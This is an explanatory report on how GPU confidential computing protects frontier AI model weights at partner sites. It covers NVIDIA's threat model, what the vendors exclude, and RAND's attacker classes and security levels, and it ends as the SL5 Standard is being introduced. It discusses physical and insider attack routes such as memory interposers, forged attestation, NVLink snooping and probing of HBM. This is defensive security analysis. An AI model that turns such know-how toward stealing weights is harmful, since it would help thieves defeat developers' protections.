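# Physical and insider attackers that GPU confidential computing leaves out of scope

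## How GPU confidential computing works and where the weights are unencrypted

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevents a server's software and administrators from accessing the contents of its AI chip. The features protect both the model and the data that users send to it. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, built the first commercial version into its H100 processor and kept it in the later Blackwell generation.

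Protecting the model matters to a developer deciding whether to run it on someone else's server. A company may want a frontier model inside its own data centre so that its documents stay there, while the developer wants to sell access to the model without handing over a copy. *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (2026) is NVIDIA's reference architecture for this arrangement. In a blog post, NVIDIA calls weight theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers.

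Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, usually a GPU. During computation, the weights sit in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the same package as the processor. The operator is the organisation that owns or runs the machines.

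A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that contains a whole virtual computer. The CPU encrypts its memory and isolates it from the host, including the hypervisor, which creates and runs virtual machines. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The signature depends on an identity key, a secret that the manufacturer fuses into the chip and that, according to NVIDIA, never reaches software, firmware or the host.

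Encryption alone cannot protect the developer's weights while the model runs, because a processor has to multiply their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed that inference (running a trained model to answer requests) requires. The weights therefore have to be in plaintext (unencrypted) somewhere on the operator's premises.

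### The path of a weight file

The developer encrypts the weights before shipping them, and the operator stores the result on ordinary disks. The operator's staff can copy this file, as can anyone who breaks into the storage, but the copy is useless without the key. The exposure at this stage lies wherever the developer keeps the key, usually a key management service that decrypts on request and does not hand out its master key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for that service:

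- **The cloud company that hosts the model.** This is the most convenient choice, but a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any chip.
- **A machine that the developer owns.** This removes the risk from policy edits. The developer then has to build a secure key service and defend its connection to the outside network.
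- **The TEE itself.** The key never leaves the protected area, though some virtual-machine TEEs lack the persistent storage that makes this easy.

Next, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that the developer built and signed, and assigns one or more GPUs to it. The image holds the program that loads and runs the model. It should contain no secrets, since the operator can inspect it. At this point the weights are still encrypted, and the developer has only the operator's claims about the machine to rely on.

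Attestation gives the developer evidence to check instead of relying on the operator's word. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence. A verifier (a service that checks evidence against the developer's policy) issues a fresh random number. A client program in the virtual machine then gathers signed evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the guest software, all tied to that number so the operator cannot replay an old answer. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features or a GPU in an unapproved state.

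*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the GPU's half of this process on an H100. The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware (cryptographic hashes of the code), and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. The attestation key then signs a report containing 64 measurement records. Five certificates link that signature to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. If the records match the values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver, the GPU passes. A pass shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware produced the report, but it doesn't show which building the GPU is in or who has access to it.

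The key service then releases the weight-decryption key, encrypted with a temporary public key that the virtual machine included in its attestation document. Only the virtual machine that holds the matching private key can decrypt the reply, so the operator can carry it over its own network without being able to read it. At this step, the people who run the verifier or the key service could still get at the weights, because they control which measurements count as approved. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover.

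The virtual machine now decrypts the file, and the weights are in plaintext for the first time on the operator's premises. The CPU works on them inside its own package. When it writes them to the server's memory modules, an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts them with a key unique to that virtual machine, so a host administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. This encryption does not protect the weights from software inside the virtual machine, so a vulnerability in the model server can expose them even when the CPU and GPU work as designed.

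The weights travel from the CPU to the GPU over a PCIe link, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in devices. The design assumes that attackers can eavesdrop on this link. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine agrees on session keys with the GPU, then encrypts the weights again with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. It places them in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read, and the GPU collects them from there. Both ends advance a counter with every message, so replaying a recorded message fails. An interposer, a device placed on a bus to record or change its signals, would record ciphertext on this link, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against interposers as a design goal.

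Outside researchers have confirmed much, but not all, of this step. Gu and colleagues dumped the shared buffers and found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping, such as queue positions, in plaintext. This exposes a record of activity to an observer and would let a hostile host reorder or repeat some commands. They could not determine whether the same is true of the data path of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, because the relevant software is closed source. An ordinary model server loads its weights through CUDA.

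Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, provide part of the missing evidence. They copied 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell B200 back to the CPU and found that calls to the decryption library covered 8.44 GiB, so essentially all of the data had crossed the link encrypted. The paper has no such count for the opposite direction, in which the weights travel, but the speed was nearly the same both ways, at about 10 GB per second, close to what one CPU core can encrypt. At that rate, filling the B200's 183 GB of usable memory takes around 18 seconds. This delay occurs when the server loads the model, and is short compared with the weeks or months the model may then run.

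Inside the GPU, copy engines with their own AES circuits decrypt the weights and write them into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that confidential mode closes to the host. The weights are unencrypted there. A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host from the region and from most of the GPU's control registers. To test the register protection, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register window of an H100 from outside, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned some other value. NVIDIA has not documented what all of those locations do, and the researchers asked it to. The GPU's memory hardware stops a compute engine that is using the protected region from accessing memory outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves.

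The weights then stay in HBM, in plaintext, for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes HBM during inference as a stable, read-only store, which the server loads with the weights once and the compute cores read on every pass through the model. Host software has no approved way to read the weights. Someone who could open the package and read the memory, or the wiring that leads to it, would get them unencrypted. NVIDIA places that kind of attack out of scope.

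### Access control over HBM and encryption of HBM

Access control protects the weights in HBM. The weights are stored there unencrypted, and circuits on the GPU control which requests can read them. If the weights were encrypted, anyone who obtained them by any route would also need a key. The lack of encryption hardly matters against a host administrator, because every request from software has to go through the GPU's circuits, but it matters a great deal against someone who bypasses those circuits. Jain and colleagues conclude that hardware probing or a firmware-level bypass could recover plaintext weights from HBM even with confidential mode switched on. Gu and colleagues add that the dense, layered packaging makes probing difficult and likely to ruin the chip. This is a real physical obstacle, but its strength depends on the attacker's equipment and on how many chips the attacker can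 lose.

Server memory modules are treated differently from HBM because they sit in sockets that a technician can reach by hand. HBM has no socket, so an ordinary interposer has nowhere to attach.

Descriptions of the technology are sometimes imprecise about this. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but the channels they then list as encrypted are the PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between GPUs, not HBM. Their study measures speed and assumes the security guarantee, so the sentence is better read as loose wording than as evidence against the other accounts. A developer told that a product encrypts data in use should ask which memory that covers.

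Encrypting HBM has a high overhead mainly because of the memory's bandwidth. *CloakLM* calls the overhead prohibitive, but published estimates vary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an order-of-magnitude figure for the H100: 3,000 GB of memory traffic per second, at roughly 75 operations per byte for encryption and authentication, comes to 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 11% of the chip's computing power. Memory traffic is also growing. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 22,000 GB per second for each of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, which by the same arithmetic would require 1.65 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, although Rubin also has more computing power. Dedicated encryption circuits would take this work off the compute cores, but they have to keep up with the memory. In the simulated GPU of *SEALing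 Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), six encryption engines handled a combined 48 GB per second, and the number of instructions completed per cycle fell by 45% to 54% on matrix multiplication. The usual method also needs a stored version number for each block of memory, so that the cipher never repeats itself. *MGX* (2020) puts this overhead at 11% of storage and bandwidth in Intel's SGX, an earlier CPU TEE, and proposes a scheme for accelerators with almost no overhead. A future chip could plausibly encrypt its HBM with acceptable overhead.

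### Why the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE

Intel (2026) states that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE". The GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights in plaintext before the GPU receives them. The driver in that virtual machine holds the session keys for the PCIe link, and the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU. Software there also collects the GPU's evidence and may check it.

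An attacker who gets inside the confidential virtual machine can therefore take the weights before they reach the GPU, or use the driver's keys and privileges to copy them back out. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. They cite eight publications on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX. Firmware and microcode updates can mitigate these flaws, so the developer also depends on the operator to install them promptly and on the verifier to reject out-of-date machines.

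Forged attestation is worse for the developer, because the attacker does not need to break into a protected machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an Intel attestation key by recording traffic on a server's memory bus, which let them sign false statements about any machine. They then presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. The attack did not break the GPU's defences. An operator who did the same to a model developer would receive the decryption key on an ordinary computer and could save the weights to disk without attacking the HBM.

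Part of the remedy is to link the pieces of evidence. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff, describe a rule under which the key holder releases secrets only when the verifier has established that the CPU, the guest software and every GPU belong together and are all in a trusted state. This rule should catch a borrowed GPU report when the CPU's evidence is genuine. It protects much less against an operator who can forge the CPU's evidence, because the proof that the parts belong together also relies on that evidence. The attestation result also describes the machine only as it was when the verifier's evidence was current. The draft assumes that nobody changes the hardware afterwards, and it requires a complete new attestation if a GPU is added later.

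## Reading what the chip vendors exclude

A threat model sets out which attacks a product should stop. When a vendor calls an attack out of scope, it makes no promise about that attack and will not count a successful one as a defect, so it may never fix the weakness. The attack may be cheap or close to impossible, and a buyer cannot tell which from the label. A developer who puts model weights on an operator's machines has to find other protection against these attacks or accept the risk.

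### NVIDIA's threat model

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which NVIDIA revised in August 2025, contains the threat model for Blackwell and for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The threat model's first two goals are that the host must not be able to read or alter the code and data in the virtual machine. The third is "protection against basic physical attacks". The white paper's one-sentence explanation is that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory (the server's ordinary memory modules) must not leak data or code.

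The white paper then sorts attacks into two lists:

- **In scope:** software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback (reinstalling an old version with known flaws), attacks on the cryptography, and the rollback or replay of data.
- **Out of scope:** sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

NVIDIA has specific defences for several of the in-scope items. On the PCIe link, it considers an attacker with a bus analyser, a common test instrument, who would record only ciphertext.

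Other defences guard against the operator's maintenance staff. Technicians can take full control of most servers through the baseboard management controller, a small second computer with its own network connection. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every path from this controller to the tenant's data and give it only general information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging chips, and the performance counters, which an observer might use to infer what the GPU is computing.

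The defence against attacks on the cryptography had a gap when the white paper came out. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) said that Hopper's multi-GPU mode could not replace its encryption keys while running. An attacker could record encrypted traffic for a long time and then try to break the cipher or the key. NVIDIA's workaround was to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one. Breaking AES this way is much less likely to succeed than the other routes to the weights, but a developer can easily remove the risk by scheduling restarts.

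The white paper excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, and the second is the one that affects whether an attacker can steal the weights. Its example of denial of service is a malicious hypervisor that cuts off the tenant's network or the GPU's power. This stops the service but doesn't give the operator the weights, and the session keys disappear when the GPU resets.

### Where "basic" ends

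NVIDIA does not define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks. The white paper gives interposers as an example of a basic attack but has no example of a sophisticated one, and it sets no limit on the attacker's budget, equipment or time with the machine. NVIDIA's usage also varies. In the white paper, recording PCIe traffic is a basic attack, but the release notes describe someone who records ciphertext in the hope of breaking it as "a sophisticated attacker".

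Several well-known methods don't clearly fit either term. An attacker can measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions to infer the secrets it is processing. An attacker can also use fault injection, which disturbs the voltage or clock to cause an exploitable error. Neither method always requires opening the chip package. The white paper's section on side-channel attacks covers the management controller, the debug port and the performance counters, but does not mention power or electromagnetic measurements. How to classify these methods is a practical question, since Gu and colleagues cite published work on electromagnetic side channels in NVIDIA GPUs.

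Neither list names hardware altered before delivery. The white paper says that hardware vendors provide ways to detect whether anyone "meaningfully modified" equipment during shipping, but this is a general statement about the industry. A buyer would need to know which modifications each vendor can detect.

The boundary was no clearer in the first version of the white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). It has the same two lists and the same sentence about interposers, but it names both PCIe and NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, as physical links that an attacker might try to read. The corresponding passage in the 2025 version names only PCIe. Both versions state that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. The 2025 version contradicts this a few pages earlier, where it describes NVLink traffic in Hopper's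 multi-GPU mode as unencrypted.

The 2023 version also describes a defence against cold boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what remains in its memory. When an H100 resets to change its confidential mode, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has erased it. This defence does not stop someone from reading the HBM while the model is running.

Gu and colleagues define a more usable boundary. Their attacker has physical access to the host and can install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, remove and reinsert it, and watch or alter the traffic between it and the CPU. They exclude "decapsulation", the removal of the package's protective material, to probe the internal wiring or the HBM, because it is difficult and risks damaging the chip.

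It is reasonable to read "basic" as ending at the edge of the GPU's package, because NVIDIA generally encrypts data that leaves the package and relies on access control for data that stays inside. But this reading comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University and does not bind NVIDIA. It also leaves power measurement, electromagnetic measurement and fault injection unclassified.

A developer negotiating with a partner should therefore ask NVIDIA to classify specific attacks in writing. The white paper is not enough for a contract in any case, because its closing notice disclaims any warranty that its information is accurate or complete.

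### What the marketing promises

NVIDIA promises broader protection on its promotional pages. *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, written for the H100, says the trusted execution environment blocks the hypervisor, the cloud provider and "anyone with physical access to the servers". The page also tells software companies that install proprietary models in a customer's data centre that their intellectual property is safe "even from someone with physical access to the deployment infrastructure". *What Is Confidential Computing?* offers data owners a "hardware-backed guarantee" against access by the infrastructure operator and "any privileged insider".

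These statements are defensible if they refer to attackers with ordinary access. A technician who steals a disk or connects a PCIe analyser gets only ciphertext. But someone with physical access can also attempt the attacks that the white paper excludes, and the promotional pages don't mention those exclusions. Where the two conflict, a developer should rely on the white paper, because it is more specific and states the limits of the protection.

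The difference matters more now that NVIDIA is selling the technology for frontier models. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported the launch of Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026. This deployment option lets frontier developers run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies and other enterprises. "Bare metal" means that the customer gets the whole machine, without a provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA says on its current product page that the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, which keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary".

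This should reduce exposure to the provider's software, since the developer controls what runs on the host. The provider still owns the building, employs the people who replace failed parts and can remove a server from its rack. The product page does not change which physical attacks are in scope. Unless NVIDIA publishes a different threat model for Confidential Bare Metal, it is prudent to assume that the white paper's exclusions apply to it too.

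### Traffic between GPUs

A frontier model doesn't fit on one GPU. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, more than the usable memory of five B200s. The GPUs that share a model constantly exchange data over NVLink, and how that link is protected depends on which hardware generation the operator has bought.

Hopper's first confidential mode assigned a single GPU to each virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one virtual machine. This mode encrypts the link to the CPU but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. NVIDIA said in its announcement of the mode that it removed NVLink encryption for performance reasons.

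A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether someone with physical access could compromise this traffic. The reply, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirmed that they could, but gave three reasons why the attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an analyser that can decode it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one. Attaching it might also disturb the signal enough for the user to notice slower performance or corrupted data.

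All three are obstacles of cost and skill. The person replying only assumed the first, that NVLink analysers are less freely available than PCIe ones. An operator with a laboratory and months of uninterrupted access would find the second and third less of a problem than a visiting technician would. Gu and colleagues treat interception at the switches or along the links as an attack that is within the threat model and that Protected PCIe does not prevent.

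The way the developer runs the model determines what an eavesdropper would obtain. In ordinary inference, each GPU keeps its own share of the weights, and NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, which can expose users' data. Weights may also cross the link if the software loads them onto one GPU and distributes them from there, or moves parts of the model to balance the load. A developer using Hopper can avoid both practices, but would still send a large volume of intermediate results over a link that an attacker can read. According to Gu and colleagues, researchers had shown that it was feasible to reconstruct deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic before CPUs and GPUs encrypted that traffic.

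NVIDIA's attestation for Protected PCIe measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches, so the developer can check the mode without relying on the operator's claim, and can write a key-release policy that refuses that mode.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to an NVIDIA reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink in August 2025, but that month's release notes still limited each confidential virtual machine to one GPU. A user in that thread later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were running with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists this configuration for the B200 and the newer B300.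 The developer's attestation policy should therefore include the driver version on a Blackwell server.

Blackwell also has hardware for encrypting the PCIe link directly, which would remove the need for bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers as of driver 590, and that Linux received initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. Link encryption should make transfers faster and reduce the opportunity for software errors, but it would not extend protection to the inside of the package.

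**Rubin.** NVIDIA's product page describes Rubin as the third generation of its confidential computing. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them into a single security domain. A confidential Blackwell virtual machine can use only one-ninth as many GPUs. The larger domain should allow very large models to run without sending data over an unprotected link between servers. The page also lists "memory" among the things the domain protects, without specifying whether this means encryption or access control.

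### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of CPU and GPU TEEs, states that the H100's HBM is unprotected and that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduced encryption for HBM and NVLink. Jain and colleagues (2026) state that HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell holds weights in plaintext behind access controls.

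Neither statement is based on an experiment. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that no cloud company was yet offering the B100 with confidential computing, which made the chip's protections hard to evaluate. Jain and colleagues describe Blackwell only in a background section.

NVIDIA's engineers left Hopper's HBM unencrypted so that the GPU could use its full memory bandwidth. They considered the HBM safe from common physical tools such as interposers because it is inside the package.

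The best evidence on Blackwell is in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, which have separate entries for two Blackwell products. The entry for the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition states that transactions between the GPU and its "external video memory DRAM are encrypted". The B200 entry is almost identical but lacks that sentence. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit on the circuit board beside the GPU, where someone could reach the wiring, while the B200's HBM is inside the GPU package. NVIDIA thus appears to have added memory encryption only to the one of the two products whose memory is exposed.

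NVIDIA's other documents are consistent with this. The 2025 white paper presents NVLink encryption as an improvement in Blackwell and makes no similar claim about HBM. For its B300 performance tests, NVIDIA lists the delay in submitting work securely and slower transfers between CPU and GPU as sources of overhead, but does not list memory bandwidth. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% in those tests, as one would expect if the GPU were reading plaintext from HBM. These test results are weaker evidence than the release notes, because sufficiently fast encryption circuits would produce similar results.

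Some of NVIDIA's wording, however, suggests that GPU memory is encrypted. The 2025 white paper refers to keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". The same phrase appears in the 2023 version, which covers only the H100, so it isn't evidence that Blackwell is different. Nor is the current product page's statement that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", because it applies to all three generations, including Hopper.

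Encryption overhead gives NVIDIA a reason to encrypt NVLink but not HBM. VentureBeat lists 1.8 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth and about 8 TB per second of HBM bandwidth for each GPU in a Blackwell GB300 system, so encrypting HBM would take more than four times the encryption throughput that NVLink needs.

On this evidence, Jain and colleagues are very probably right that the B200 and B300 keep weights in plaintext in HBM. NVIDIA has not said so outright in the documents discussed here, and Rubin is less certain because its documentation is so general. A developer should assume plaintext HBM on all three generations until NVIDIA confirms otherwise for a specific product.

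### Intel and AMD on server memory

NVIDIA's goal of stopping interposers on DDR memory depends on the CPU vendors, who promise less than that goal requires. The GPU has no control over the server's memory modules, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave protecting the data there to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors".

AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP covers offline reading of memory modules, as in a cold boot attack, but excludes manipulation of the memory bus while the virtual machine is running. Intel says its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. When researchers demonstrated interposer attacks on server memory, including TEE.fail, both companies responded that such attacks were outside the scope of their protection.

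NVIDIA therefore treats this attack as in scope, but the CPU vendors, whose processors would have to stop it, do not. Only the CPU vendors can change how the CPU encrypts its memory, so their position is the one that matters. For a developer, this exclusion is a more immediate problem than the exclusion of HBM probing, because a technician can reach the server's memory modules by hand.

### Accelerators from AMD, Google and AWS

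AMD, Google and AWS also design accelerators that can run frontier models. NVIDIA's scope statements do not apply to these chips, and AMD's statement about SEV-SNP covers only its CPUs. A developer considering one of these accelerators needs to learn from its maker which connections carry plaintext outside the package, whether the accelerator's memory is encrypted, and which physical attacks the maker excludes.

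Google and AWS usually operate the accelerators they design, so a developer would be relying on one company for both the machines and the proof that they are secure, unless an outside party can verify that proof. When NVIDIA's chips run in another company's data centre, NVIDIA's attestation gives the developer some evidence from a company other than the operator.

### Scope by attack and vendor

The entries below cover NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. "Unstated" means that the vendor lists the attack as neither in scope nor out of scope.

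| Attack | Vendor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator reads GPU memory through software | NVIDIA | In scope |
| Technician uses the management controller or debug port | NVIDIA | In scope |
| Interposer on the PCIe link | NVIDIA | In scope |
| Interposer on server memory (DDR) | NVIDIA | In scope, but dependent on the CPU |
| Interposer on server memory (DDR) | Intel | Out of scope |
| Interposer on server memory (DDR) | AMD | Out of scope |
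| Offline reading of server memory modules | AMD | In scope |
| Interposer on NVLink, Hopper multi-GPU mode | NVIDIA | Unstated; traffic is in plaintext |
| Interposer on NVLink, Blackwell | NVIDIA | Unstated; traffic is encrypted |
| Opening the package to probe HBM or internal wiring | NVIDIA | Out of scope, as Gu and colleagues interpret "sophisticated" |
| Measuring power or electromagnetic emissions | NVIDIA | Unstated |
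| Fault injection through voltage or clock | NVIDIA | Unstated |
| Hardware altered before delivery | NVIDIA | Unstated |
| Denial of service | NVIDIA | Out of scope |

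## Choosing the security level and the attackers it must stop

Whether a developer can accept the chip makers' exclusions depends on who is likely to try to steal the weights. A bribed technician and an intelligence service may attack the same server, but with very different amounts of money, equipment and time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats the attacker definitions unchanged and applies them to the research techniques behind AI models.

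### The five attacker classes and security levels

Each class describes the people, time and money behind a single operation. OC stands for operational capacity.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
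| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group, industrial spies or malicious insider |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

OC3 is the most varied class, with both criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND groups them because defending against either takes about as much investment. An insider has much less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do whatever an OC3 attacker can. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year,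 but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe systems that can probably stop the attacker class with the same number, OC1 to OC5. RAND's claim is weaker for the top level. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. Experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

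RAND leaves developers to decide which level a model needs. A partner site, where another organisation runs the data centre that holds the developer's weights, needs at least SL3. SL2's threat model omits insiders, and everyone who works at a partner site is a potential insider. A developer should aim for SL4 if it expects ordinary state espionage, and for SL5 if a state might make stealing the model a top priority.

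Location also affects the choice of security level. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that the attacker is a foreign country working in secret. Weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations on their own soil.

### How likely physical and insider attacks are to succeed

The experts estimated each class's chance of success with 38 kinds of attack. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are RAND's scores for the physical and insider attacks that matter most at a partner site:

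| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
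| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The target in these estimates is an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

The first two rows understate the risk from an operator, who doesn't need to break in. The third row is more informative. It covers devices with special physical protection, such as smartcards and hardware security modules (HSMs), which store cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. The experts gave an OC5 attacker a 40% to 60% chance of getting past this protection. NVIDIA does not promise comparable protection for its GPUs, although their dense packaging also makes physical attacks harder.

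The score of 1 for OC3 in that row applies to hardened devices. It should not reassure a developer about the rest of the server, because the ordinary memory modules that TEE.fail tapped are not hardened.

Bribery and extortion score much higher than hardware penetration at OC3. A criminal group that cannot get inside a GPU package may still be able to bribe someone to open a server.

Each score covers one operation, so the risk grows with repeated attempts. If three OC4 operations each have a 20% to 40% chance of penetrating a device's protection, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% to 78%.

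All these numbers are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND reports that their answers varied widely for physical, supply-chain and human attacks. The scores are good enough for ranking threats, but they are not measured probabilities.

### Conditions for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5

RAND generally assigns a security measure to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop. Hardware penetration first scores above 1 at OC4, and SL4 is also the first level that calls for confidential computing. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024, so the requirement applies "when available". It has three conditions:

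1. The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
2. The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and stores that key nowhere else.
3. The TEE runs only prespecified code that has passed an audit and carries a signature. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

NVIDIA's GPUs do not meet the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, and cited NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on the H100. NVIDIA promised protection against basic physical attacks in that white paper, so RAND evidently did not consider this enough. NVIDIA promises no more in the 2025 version.

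Read literally, the second condition is not met by the usual way of delivering weights, because the key comes from outside the TEE. To comply, the TEE could receive the weights over an encrypted connection, then encrypt them for storage with a key it generates and never releases. This change would not stop an operator who can forge attestation.

The third condition is largely under the developer's control, since the developer builds and signs the virtual machine's image, but auditing all the software in that image is difficult. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so much other code. It cites CUDA and PyTorch as examples of software with too many dependencies, or too much flexibility, to be reliably secure.

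A GPU that met all three conditions would still be only part of an SL4 system. RAND asks for four independent security layers at this level, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely. The CPU's TEE and the GPU's protections count as at most one layer, because an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine defeats both.

SL4 also includes a policy that third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected setup around them. Read strictly, this policy is hard to reconcile with a partner site, where a third party owns the building and can touch the servers. Yet RAND intends its levels to cover deployment on another organisation's premises.

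At SL5, RAND expects every production copy of the model, including copies on another organisation's premises, to run in an HSM-like device built for machine learning. The device would store the weights themselves, whereas an ordinary HSM stores only keys. Its hardware would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning, so even signed code could not export the weights.

A tamperproof enclosure would protect this device against advanced physical attacks. RAND specifies "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6" for the enclosure, which must be a mistake, because FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels. RAND most plausibly meant Level 4, the highest. It cautions that compliance may not be enough and recommends consulting national security agencies. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and considered SL5 unachievable.

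### The SL5 Standard's accelerator controls

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) develop SL5 into more specific requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The task force expects to revise it significantly.

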